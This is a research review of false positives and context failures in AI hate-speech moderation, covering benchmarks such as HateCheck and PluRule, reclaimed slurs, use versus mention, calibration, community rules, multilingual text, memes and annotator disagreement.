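### Harmless posts that resemble abuse

Researchers have found false alarms in several kinds of speech:

- Neutral mentions of a group: "I live with two Muslims."
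- Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use with pride or affection: "Queer and proud since 1998."
- Dialect, such as African American English: "Ain't nobody mad at you."
- Friendly profanity: "You did it, you magnificent bastard!"
- Quotation: "The sign in the window said 'No Irish'."
- Counterspeech, meaning replies that condemn hate: "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting."

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) isolates such cases by matching hateful sentences with harmless ones that differ by only a few words. "I hate immigrants" is paired with "I love immigrants", and a model that flags both is probably reacting to the word "immigrants". The suite has 18 tests of hateful speech and 11 of harmless speech, with 3,728 sentences in all. The researchers chose the tests after reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online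 hate. Five annotators checked each sentence and rarely disagreed about the labels.

Röttger and colleagues tried the sentences on two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets, and on Perspective's score for identity attacks. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) later reported error rates for a prompted Llama 3, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. The table shows the percentage of harmless sentences that each system flagged.

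| Harmless sentences | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, other tweets | Perspective | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swearing | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 8.0 |
| Praise for a group | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 14.7 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 37.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 70.7 |
| Replies that quote hate | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 93.8 |
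| Replies that refer to hate directly | 70.9 | 70.2 | 81.6 | 80.5 |

Llama 3 made far fewer mistakes than the older systems on neutral and positive mentions, but it was no better with reclaimed slurs or counterspeech. None of the systems often mistook harmless swearing for hate speech, though a system that scores toxicity or profanity might well flag the same sentences.

### Models from 2026

Newer models flag much less harmless speech. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four current models from Chinese developers. Their prompt asked the models to look for "hate_speech" and gave two possible labels, but no definition. Balanced accuracy was between 0.953 and 0.966, so none of the models can have flagged more than about 9% of the harmless sentences, compared with 52% for Perspective.

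Some of the old errors remain. One of the four models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of the 173 replies that quote hate in order to condemn it. In its explanations, it often identified the phrase as a quotation but still treated it as a reason to flag the post. Another, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 13 sentences about Black people, 8 of which contained a reclaimed slur.

All four models flagged the same 26 sentences that HateCheck labels harmless, but most of these flags aren't clear mistakes. In 24 of the sentences, the abuse is aimed at an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such abuse harmless because its definition of hate speech covers only protected groups, but a forum that bans personal attacks would want it flagged.

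The improvement is probably real, but HateCheck may overestimate it. Its sentences have been public for years, so developers may have trained newer models on them and their labels. The sentences also average only about nine words, and real posts are often messier.

### Reclaimed slurs and dialect

Reclaimed slurs seem much harder to classify in real posts. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four moderation systems on 300 posts, 100 each with the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% were reclaimed uses.

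The systems' agreement with the community's majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that figure, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly all of them agreed with the community less than expected by chance.

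The annotators had an advantage because they were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. Chance and Chang don't describe giving the models this instruction. There is some reason to flag a slur when the speaker is unknown, so the missing information may explain part of the disagreement. The general models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

WildGuard, a guard model meant mainly for chatbot requests, flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one.

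There is less evidence on dialect. HateCheck doesn't test it, so a high score there doesn't show that a model treats African American English fairly. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services and attributed between 1% and 7% of the false alarms it examined to dialect, depending on the service. It also cites work by Sap and colleagues, who found that surface features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech labels than features of white-aligned English did. None of these figures comes from a prompted 2026 model.

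### Using hateful words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the phrase to attack Jews, while someone who writes that the charge "Jews are born greedy" comes from medieval stereotypes only mentions it.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this distinction on hateful statements paired with experts' replies to them. The material repeated in the replies was mostly phrases and claims rather than single slurs. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used or mentioned hateful language, it mistook 20% of the replies for uses. When they asked whether each text was hate speech, it flagged 8.9% of the replies and 80% of the hateful statements.

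GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies to hate and misinformation that it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.5% of those it had correctly read as mentions. This fits the idea that misreading a mention leads to a false alarm, although unusually difficult replies could also cause both errors.

The researchers then defined the distinction in GPT-4's prompt, added that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave worked examples, and told the model to reason step by step.

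| Prompt | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No teaching | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| Examples only | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| Instruction only | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| Everything, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% |

Teaching the distinction was clearly helpful, though the numbers are small. The published percentages are consistent with a drop from about 23 flagged replies to 4. The full prompt also did better than the examples or the instruction alone, but it caught slightly less hate.

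GPT-4 wrongly flagged a larger share of replies with quotation marks than of those without, although the marks might be expected to help a model recognise a mention. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to quote the most severe language word for word. The finding is shaky for hate speech, where only about seven replies had quotation marks, judging by the percentages.

### Group names next to hostile topics

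In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) looked for false alarms in text without obviously toxic words. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on 1,200 posts each from Latent Hatred and SBIC and 260 statements from ToxiGen. Half the items in each set were hateful, and the researchers removed any that contained profanity. Each prompt included six examples.

The table shows some of the results for Latent Hatred. The last column, the share of harmless tweets flagged, is calculated from precision and recall.

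| Model | Form of the question | Precision | Recall | Harmless tweets flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes or no | 0.76 | 0.63 | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes or no, then explain | 0.73 | 0.72 | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B | Fill in "hateful" or "neutral" | 0.60 | 0.93 | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes or no, then explain | 0.65 | 0.61 | 33% |
| Mixtral | Yes or no | 0.58 | 0.83 | 61% |
| Mixtral | Multiple choice | 0.52 | 1.00 | 93% |

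Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to the combination of sensitive groups and sensitive topics. One harmless tweet in the dataset reads "vandals target black women Maryland home". It reports a crime against black women, but it contains the group's name alongside "vandals" and "target". The models performed much better on ToxiGen, where a typical harmless statement is about Muslims migrating in the 19th century.

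This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing only the group or topic in a tweet. The ToxiGen example also names a group, so naming one evidently wasn't enough to cause a false alarm. And the harmless tweets in Latent Hatred come mostly from hate groups' accounts, so some of the apparent false alarms may be reasonable readings of ambiguous tweets.

Sensitivity to groups can't fully explain why models flag harmless speech, because the form of the question also has a large effect. With the multiple-choice prompt, Mixtral flagged every post in SBIC, harmless or not, but caught only 16% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. This looks more like the effect of an unstable prompt than of a consistently cautious model.

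### When confidence scores bunch together

A platform could tolerate many false alarms if the model gave them low confidence scores, because moderators could then review the uncertain cases. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model for a percentage, counted how often it gave the same answer to varied prompts, and read the probability of the answer token.

Under every measure, the confidence scores stayed in a narrow range whether the dataset was easy or hard. Llama 2's answers to the same item usually agreed more than 90% of the time. That was close to its accuracy on ToxiGen (92%) but well above its accuracy on Latent Hatred (roughly 65%). Mixtral's token probabilities on Latent Hatred were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, and they looked well calibrated only because its accuracy there happened to be 61%.

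Another problem with the stated percentages is that the models may simply have copied the pattern in the prompt. Its six examples came with confidence figures of 60%, 70% or 90%, which average 73%, and the models' own figures fell mostly between 70% and 80%.

Bunched scores make it hard to choose a threshold. Suppose a model flags 100 posts, 70 correctly and 30 wrongly, and gives them only two scores:

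| Score | Correct flags | Wrong flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 10 |

If the platform acts on every flag, its precision is 70%. If it raises the threshold to 0.93, it loses 20 correct flags, and precision rises only to 50/70, or 71%. At 0.96, it acts on nothing. If correct flags had mostly scored above 0.9 and wrong ones mostly below 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 would have removed most of the errors and few of the correct flags.

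Some later models give more useful confidence scores. Wang and Song asked four models how confident they were in each answer and measured how well the scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.925 for GLM, 0.904 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.778 for MiniMax. MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its wrong answers, so sending low-confidence posts to a person would catch few of its errors but many of GLM's. HateCheck is an easy test for these models, and the scores may separate correct answers from wrong ones less well on ambiguous posts.

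### Services that flag too much and too little

Hartmann and colleagues audited services that are sold ready-made. Most of the developers disclose little about the models behind them, so the results are only indirect evidence about prompted models. The researchers sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows error rates on HateXplain, where the hate is mostly explicit, and on ToxiGen, where it is mostly implicit.

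| Service | HateXplain, harmless flagged | HateXplain, hate missed | ToxiGen, harmless flagged | ToxiGen, hate missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

(OpenAI's last figure doesn't fit its published accuracy of 70.3%, which implies that it missed about 54%.)

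A service that relies heavily on certain words can flag harmless posts that contain them and miss hateful posts that don't. To check this, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the wrong decisions. Names of groups, such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim", were among the words that contributed most to false alarms. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" contributed to missed hate.

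The researchers also read a sample of the false alarms. Neutral sentences in which a group name had triggered the flag accounted for 27% of the codes they assigned for Microsoft, 15% for OpenAI and 6% for Perspective. Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9%, depending on the service. The researchers judged a few of the flagged sentences to be hateful despite their labels, so those alarms weren't false.

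Poorly chosen cut-offs caused some of the errors. On ToxiGen, Perspective classified only 61.6% of the statements correctly, but its AUC was 0.83, so it ranked hateful statements above harmless ones fairly well. A lower cut-off would have caught much more of the hate but also flagged more harmless statements.

### Three possible causes

**Group names often co-occur with abuse in training data.** Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the HateXplain sentences with neutral names for minority groups were labelled hateful. A classifier trained on such data can do well by treating the name as evidence of hate. In the HateCheck study, two BERT models had the same design but were trained on different tweets, and one flagged neutral mentions almost twice as often as the other, which supports this explanation. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped minority group names for majority ones, the minority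 names usually got higher hate scores, with a particularly large gap for "gay".

Automatic detectors for chatbot output still flag harmless text. *DART* (2026) examined answers whose hate scores had risen sharply after a model was retrained. A detector flagged 68% of them, and still flagged 46% after another model had reworded them. A faithful answer often has to name the group under discussion or repeat the claim it rejects.

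Group names are a weaker explanation for false alarms by prompted models in 2026. When Wang and Song compared 96 harmless sentences that differed only in the group named, most differences in false alarms between groups disappeared. The group name had more effect on how often hate was missed. Hy4 Preview's miss rate for hateful sentences about women was 8.3 percentage points above its average for the same sentences about other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but flagged the same sentence about trans people.

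Developers train chat models to avoid producing harmful text, often using human ratings of the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training can make models overly cautious about sensitive groups. Llama Guard's many false alarms on Bluesky posts fit this idea, though the model's size or training material could also explain them.

One comparison is evidence against the safety-training explanation. Gligorić and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5 that they describe as lacking training on human feedback. It flagged 25.6% of the replies that condemned hate, while the chat version flagged 11.1%. The versions may differ in other ways, so this doesn't rule out an effect of safety training. A better test would be to give the same prompts to one model before and after that training. Until someone does this, safety training is the least well-supported of the three explanations.

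Prompted models may flag harmless speech because their prompts don't include exceptions. For example, a prompt that bans hateful language may not specify whether quoting it counts. Gligorić and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation, because they changed only the prompt and false alarms fell sharply. Detailed rules also reduced flags in the Bluesky study, and retrieved examples, some of them harmless, reduced over-sensitivity in Kim and Lee's study.

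Stating an exception doesn't always work, though. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, but Llama 3 got worse. The models also repeated words from the definitions in their explanations, whichever label they chose. Wang and Song's models avoided most false alarms without any stated exceptions, so newer models seem to apply many of the usual ones already. An explicit exception is probably most useful where a platform's rule is unusual, or where a model recognises a quotation but penalises it anyway, as MiniMax did.

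### What fewer false alarms cost

Measures that reduce false alarms usually let some hate through. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two kinds of post apart. That may be slightly too harsh, since the score fell about twice as much for reclaimed posts, but some real abuse would still fall below the threshold.

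Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of post is. With the full teaching prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 73 fewer replies condemning hateful statements per 1,000, but missed about 24 more hateful statements per 1,000. If a forum has equal numbers of both, the prompt prevents about three false alarms for each extra miss. If hateful statements are ten times as common as the replies, it causes about three extra misses for each false alarm it prevents. People who learn of the exception could also put their own abuse in quotation marks to avoid being flagged.

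A narrower definition can cause errors that its writer didn't foresee. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists protected characteristics such as race, religion and national origin but doesn't mention immigration status. Hy4 then missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list. The list includes sex, but adding the definition didn't significantly reduce the model's extra misses for women.

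## What goes wrong when meaning depends on the thread, the community, the language or the image?

"You should go home" contains no insult. It is kind as a reply to "I've had a fever since lunch" but hostile as a reply to "My parents came here from Somalia". It is affectionate if the poster has just written that she misses Mogadishu and the reply comes from her sister. A support forum for refugees might still remove the sentence, whoever wrote it, because so many of its members have heard it used as an insult.

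A model given only those four words can't get all of these cases right, because its input lacks the necessary information. A platform can add that information. But a model can also misread the previous message or the forum's rules when they are in its input, and adding more won't fix that.

To tell these problems apart, researchers can give a model the same posts with and without the extra information. They also have to count both the abuse it misses and the harmless posts it wrongly flags. If seeing the previous message merely makes a model flag more of everything, it will catch more abuse but also flag more harmless posts, without getting better at distinguishing the two.

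### How often the previous message matters

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the comment before it and the title of the discussion. The two groups labelled 13 comments (5.2%) differently. Nine were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it. One of the researchers' examples is "Great argument!", which is hard to judge without knowing that it was a reply to someone who had just called another person stupid.

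The 5.2% figure may understate how much context matters. Of the 250 comments, 16 were toxic in context, and nine of those looked harmless alone, so a moderator without the thread would have missed more than half of the toxic comments. The sample is tiny, though, and two groups of three raters would sometimes disagree even if they saw the same thing. The study had no comparison group to measure how often.

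The researchers then collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them labelled in context, and trained classifiers with and without the previous comment, but found no reliable benefit from including it. Perspective's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when they pasted the previous comment in front of the new one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that comments whose meaning depends on context were too rare for the classifiers to learn from. They were probably also too rare for a good test. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, which leaves about 30 for each round of testing.

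Later results were mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* cites a 2023 study in which adding news headlines and earlier comments raised F1 by 2 points for detecting hate and by 6 for identifying its type. It also cites studies in which generic context made no difference or made results worse.

There is less evidence about how much the speaker matters. *Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) tested four classifiers on replies to tweets and found that what people posted was more useful than information about their accounts. The speaker may still matter, because account data wouldn't usually reveal that the person replying is the poster's sister.

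### Giving newer models the conversation

Fine-tuned classifiers still gain little from the previous comment. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) trained four small multilingual models on 7,388 pairs of English or Danish posts and replies. The best model's average F1 over three tasks rose from 81.6% to 82.0% when its input included the post being replied to. For hateful replies alone, its F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.67, while another model's fell from 0.55 to 0.37. The people who labelled the replies had seen both texts, so a lack of context during labelling can't explain the weak result.

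Prompted models can systematically misread conversation. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, label 1.25 million news comments. It flagged 12% of the harmless comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

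Including the previous comment did not solve this, even though it shows that "you" is the person being answered. Yue and Vance tested this by measuring how the share of toxic comments changes as a thread gets deeper. The share falls slightly in the human labels but rises in Haiku's because deeper replies address someone more often. Among replies, adding the previous comment widened the gap between Haiku's trend and the human one from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. Claude Sonnet's gap stayed practically the same.

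Missing context doesn't seem to explain Haiku's gap from the human raters, who had judged each comment alone and might not have seen hostility that Haiku detected. Other raters relabelled about 9,900 of the replies with the previous comment in view. They called only 1.2% of them toxic, and Haiku's gap from their trend was even larger, at 2.05 points per level.

Including the previous comment in the prompt also made Haiku relatively more lenient towards people who replied to toxic comments. It flagged 69% of the toxic replies to toxic comments and 73% of the toxic replies to civil ones, compared with 68% and 65% without the previous comment. Going easier on someone who was provoked might be reasonable, but the human raters shifted the other way, finding a stronger link between toxic comments and toxic replies when they could see the previous comment.

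Haiku had the relevant text in these tests, so its errors were mostly errors of reading. They were also hard to correct by prompting. When Yue and Vance told it that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, the gap grew by 0.26 points per level, and when they let it reason at length, by 0.83. (They ran both of these tests without the previous comment.)

Moderation tools are also less accurate when posts appear in invented conversations. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote two conversations around each of about 2,500 short posts from ToxiGen, one harmful and one harmless. Each conversation added one comment before the post and one after it. Members of the group that each post was about then judged whether the post was toxic. The added comments changed some labels from toxic to non-toxic and others from non-toxic to toxic. Existing moderation tools, including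 OpenAI's, averaged 63.6% accuracy on the whole dataset and 59.6% on the posts with conversations. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right roughly 60% of the time.

A Llama model fine-tuned on the dataset did better than any of the existing tools, and its lead was larger on posts with conversations (9%, compared with 5.5% on the full test set). Models can therefore learn to use this kind of context. But GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and its tidy exchanges may be easier to learn from than real arguments.

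### Finding the evidence and understanding it

Even when a whole thread contains the information a model needs, the model may struggle to use it, because long discussions branch and the important comment may be far from the one under review. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) measured this difficulty with 1,462 questions about 94 complete discussions from Reddit and two other sites. The questions cover matters such as where a chain of replies changes subject or how one participant's position develops, not toxicity.

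With the whole discussion in the prompt, 18 models answered an average of 43.9% of four-option questions correctly. Their accuracy rose to 55.0% when the researchers supplied only the relevant part. People who read the full discussions scored 72.4%. Difficulty finding the relevant part therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 28.5-point gap between models and people, and the other 17 or so remained even when the models were given only that part.

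The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may do better. The result suggests that platforms should give a moderation model only the relevant comments instead of the entire thread, but that this alone won't be enough.

### Rules that differ between communities

Some rules are almost universal on Reddit and others are local. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) examined 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 communities. Racist and homophobic slurs broke the norms in most of these communities. Whether moderators removed support for Donald Trump or criticism of him depended on the community.

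Communities can also treat the same offence as a violation of different rules. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) describes a comment on a gaming forum that called another user a "stupid idiot". A classifier given only the comment labelled it harassment. The forum had no rule called harassment, so its moderators had removed the comment for incivility.

The largest recent test of community rules is *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026). It contains 13,371 pairs of Reddit comments from 1,989 communities, with 2,885 different rules and nine main languages. In each pair, one comment drew a public reply from a moderator who cited a rule, and the other came from the same discussion and drew no such reply. The model receives the community's description and all its rules, and must pick the rule that the comment breaks or answer "No rules broken".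 A model that always answers "No rules broken" scores 50%.

Kachwala and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, all of which can read images as well as text. They first gave the models only the comment, then added the earlier comments in the thread, the original post, labels showing who wrote what, and finally any images. The table gives percentages for the comment alone and for the full context.

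| Model | Violations matched to the right rule | Compliant comments passed | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 24.1 → 32.6 | 75.1 → 64.3 | 49.6 → 48.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.9 → 29.9 | 74.1 → 69.6 | 51.0 → 49.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 30.2 → 31.6 | 70.1 → 72.9 | 50.2 → 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.9 → 42.6 | 69.2 → 72.7 | 55.0 → 57.6 |

Context improved GPT-5.2's decisions by reducing both kinds of error, but the gain was under three points. It mainly made the smallest Qwen model flag more comments. That model matched more violations to the right rule but also wrongly flagged more compliant comments, so its accuracy fell slightly. If a study had reported only how many violations each model caught, the smallest model would have appeared to gain the most from context.

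Model size also helped a little. With full context, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen scored about four points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version. Versions of Qwen trained to reason before answering did worse than the ordinary ones, and GPT-5.2 did about as well with low reasoning effort as with high.

These scores look worse than they are. A program that never flags anything gets 50% but is useless to a moderator, while GPT-5.2 named the exact rule for more than 40% of the violations, compared with roughly one in eight for random guessing. The "compliant" comments may also include violations that nobody noticed, and the researchers favored low-scoring comments when choosing that group. The researchers also matched comments from before March 2023 to the rules in force in November 2025, some of which may have changed.

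Some of the errors would hardly matter in practice. In a discussion about a hotel in Santa Monica, one user told another, "You must work for Dell", and then called the hotel's owner a right-wing "a-hole". The forum has a rule against accusing people of being paid shills, which the moderator cited. GPT-5.2 had the thread and this rule in its prompt, but it chose the rule about respecting other users, and its reasoning covered only the insult. A moderator who followed its advice would still have removed the comment, but given the user the wrong reason.

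Accuracy also depended on the kind of rule. GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion, but 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort comments. Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models have absorbed universal standards but struggle with local ones. That is plausible, although how widespread a type of rule was correlated only weakly with how well the models applied it. The wording may explain part of the difference. A newcomer learns very little from "No low-effort posts", and a human volunteer would also need to see what the moderators usually remove.

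### Past decisions as a guide to local norms

If the written rules leave out some of what moderators do, past decisions should supply part of it. Mazzoni and Failla tested this with two models, Jev and Laya, on nearly all of PluRule's test pairs. They first gave Jev the full list of rules, then also included as many as five similar past decisions from the same community. Jev's accuracy rose from 48.4% to 53.6%. It matched 43.9% of the violations to the right rule, up from 35.3%, and passed slightly more of the compliant comments (63.2%, up from 61.4%). The past decisions therefore gave Jev information that the rules hadn't. Laya gained only 1.4 points.

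Jev had gained more than twice as much in the six large Reddit communities, which have plenty of past decisions. The way PluRule is split into training and test sets probably explains much of the difference. The past decisions came from the training set, which includes only 861 of the 1,989 communities in the test set. The other 1,128 have one test pair each, so about 40% of the test pairs had no past decisions from their own community.

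Jev's highest score on the test was 58.3%, slightly above GPT-5.2's best. It got this score when it had past decisions but no written rules, and could choose only among the rules those decisions cited. But Jev passed 90% of the compliant comments and found the right rule for only 26.5% of the violations, so it scored well largely by flagging fewer comments.

Training on many communities may help where a forum has no archive. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models on moderation data from Reddit and Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. The models receive all of a community's rules and pick the one that best fits a comment. They outperformed earlier systems and also worked on communities and rules that weren't in their training data.

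### Other languages and informal spelling

Language models learn from far more English than Amharic or Tatar. In the 2024 detoxification contest, the GPT-3.5 entry did well in English but very badly in Amharic. Hate detection is harder to compare across languages because the datasets usually also differ in their sources and labels.

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 averaged only 28.1 out of 100 on Lyu and colleagues' Chinese posts and 21.0 on their English ones. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored about 23 in both languages. The Chinese average gives credit for partly correct quotations and the English scoring is stricter, so GPT-5.4's higher Chinese score doesn't mean that it understands Chinese hate better.

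The Danish and English posts that Dencker and colleagues used are a somewhat better comparison, because annotators followed the same definitions in both languages. The researchers' fine-tuned models substantially outperformed Jev, especially in Danish. Only 1,189 of the 7,388 pairs were Danish, so even about a thousand local labels may be worth collecting. However, Jev had no training on these labels, and different people labelled the two languages.

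Missing context can account for part of what looks like a language problem. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports a test of models on 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. When the researchers added a two-sentence description of the video to the prompt, recall rose by 0.12 on average. F1 rose by up to 0.10, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 0.819 with the description. However, a rise in F1 doesn't rule out that the models simply flagged more comments.

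A comment such as "She got what she deserved" is hard to judge in any language without knowing whether the video shows a prize-giving or an assault. Video descriptions might therefore have helped just as much with English comments. People wrote the descriptions by hand, so a platform would need an automatic way to produce them. The descriptions also sometimes missed what the commenters discussed.

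Informal spelling can also make words hard for a model to interpret. In Roman Urdu, the word for "very" can be spelled "bohat", "bahut" or "bht", and one spelling may be common in the model's training data while another is almost absent. A word list or examples in the prompt can supply the unfamiliar spellings, much as they can explain a coded term. Examples seemed to help GPT-3.5 with Roman Urdu.

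A model may translate each word of a message correctly and still mistake teasing for abuse. Friends who mix Urdu and English, for example, might tease each other with "yaar, you're such a kamina", where "yaar" means friend and "kamina" is roughly "scoundrel". Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nozza, in which models applied to a new language mistook harmless uses of taboo expressions for signs of hate.

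Translating everything into English before moderating it can remove the evidence of toxicity. If a Chinese writer replaces a slur with an ordinary word that sounds similar, a faithful translation may contain only the ordinary word, and even an English model that is good at detecting hate would miss the slur.

### When a caption and a picture are harmless separately

A caption can change the meaning of a picture. Suppose one photograph shows refugees arriving at a railway station and another shows the same people locked in a detention camp. Neither the photographs nor their captions are hateful.

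| Caption | Arriving at the station | Locked in the camp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You should go home" | Hostile | Sympathetic |
| "You should stay here" | Welcoming | Hostile |

A system that scores the caption and the picture separately and adds the results can't classify all four correctly. Call the scores of the two captions *g* (go home) and *h* (stay here), and those of the two pictures *s* (station) and *c* (camp). The system flags a combination if its total is above a threshold *t*. To flag the hostile combinations, it needs:

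*g* + *s* > *t* and *h* + *c* > *t*

To pass the other two, it needs:

*g* + *c* ≤ *t* and *h* + *s* ≤ *t*

Adding the first pair gives *g* + *h* + *s* + *c* > 2*t*, while adding the second gives *g* + *h* + *s* + *c* ≤ 2*t*. These can't both be true, so no choice of scores works.

Vision-language models don't have this limit because they process the words and the picture in the same network, but they may still fail to connect an image with what it refers to. A photograph of a Black family beside a slice of watermelon refers to an old racist stereotype in the United States, and it might mean nothing to a reader elsewhere. A model that can identify the people and the fruit, and can explain the stereotype, could still describe the photograph as a picnic and miss the reference.

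Recent moderation benchmarks include many pictures but provide little evidence about this problem. GPT-5.2's accuracy on PluRule was 57.6% with images and 57.7% without them. But those images came from the original posts, not the comments under review, and the test set has only 1,190 images for 2,834 pairs, so most pairs had no image.

Majumdar and colleagues had models judge Bluesky posts one at a time, without their threads. Most of the labels covered things such as nudity and gore, which are usually visible in the picture. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models handle memes, where a joke may depend on both the image and the text.

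A more basic problem is that a text-only system cannot see images. When Mazzoni and Failla ran Jev on the Bluesky posts with descriptions in place of the pictures, it still separated safe posts from unsafe ones well, with an AUC of 0.89 before they added any past decisions. The descriptions evidently kept much of what mattered for these posts, but they might work less well for a meme. The description "A crowd at a railway station" leaves out who the people are, so the meme's text, "You should go home", looks harmless. Giving the model the picture itself would fix this, provided the model can read images.

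Researchers could test whether a vision-language model misreads memes by showing it all four combinations in the table and asking who is in the picture and whom the caption addresses. If the model can't identify the refugees, it needs better information about the picture. If it identifies them correctly but still labels "You should go home" as friendly, a more detailed description of the picture won't help.

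## Whose judgement are the models scored against?

Most of the scores reported so far measure how often a model agrees with a reference label, the answer that researchers treat as correct. These labels come from human annotators. Usually several of them judge each post, and the researchers use the majority's answer as the label.

### What a majority vote hides

Suppose three of five annotators call a post toxic. The dataset records "toxic", so a model that answers "not toxic" is marked wrong, although it agrees with two of the five. It would get the same score if all five had called the post toxic.

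This can make two models look further apart than they are. Take 100 posts, 60 with unanimous labels and 40 split three to two. Model A matches the majority on all 100, so its accuracy is 100%. Model B matches the unanimous labels but sides with the minority on every split post, so its accuracy is 60%. Now compare both with the individual annotators:

- Model A agrees with 60 × 1 + 40 × 0.6 = 84% of the judgements.
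- Model B agrees with 60 × 1 + 40 × 0.4 = 76% of them.

The gap shrinks from 40 points to 8.

When annotators disagree about a post, its label also depends partly on who happens to be on the panel. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a post toxic, about 68% of random five-person panels would label it toxic by majority vote, and the rest would label it non-toxic.

Some researchers label the posts themselves. Majumdar and colleagues did this for ModerationBench, with two of them judging each post and a third settling disagreements. Their agreement was 0.81, where 0 is chance, but only 0.27 when they compared conflicting model decisions. High agreement on a whole dataset may just mean most of the posts are easy. None of the labels came from expert moderators.

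A second check can correct mistaken labels, like the ones He and colleagues found among the election tweets, but it can't settle a disagreement between two people who have both read the post carefully.

### Who disagrees, and about what

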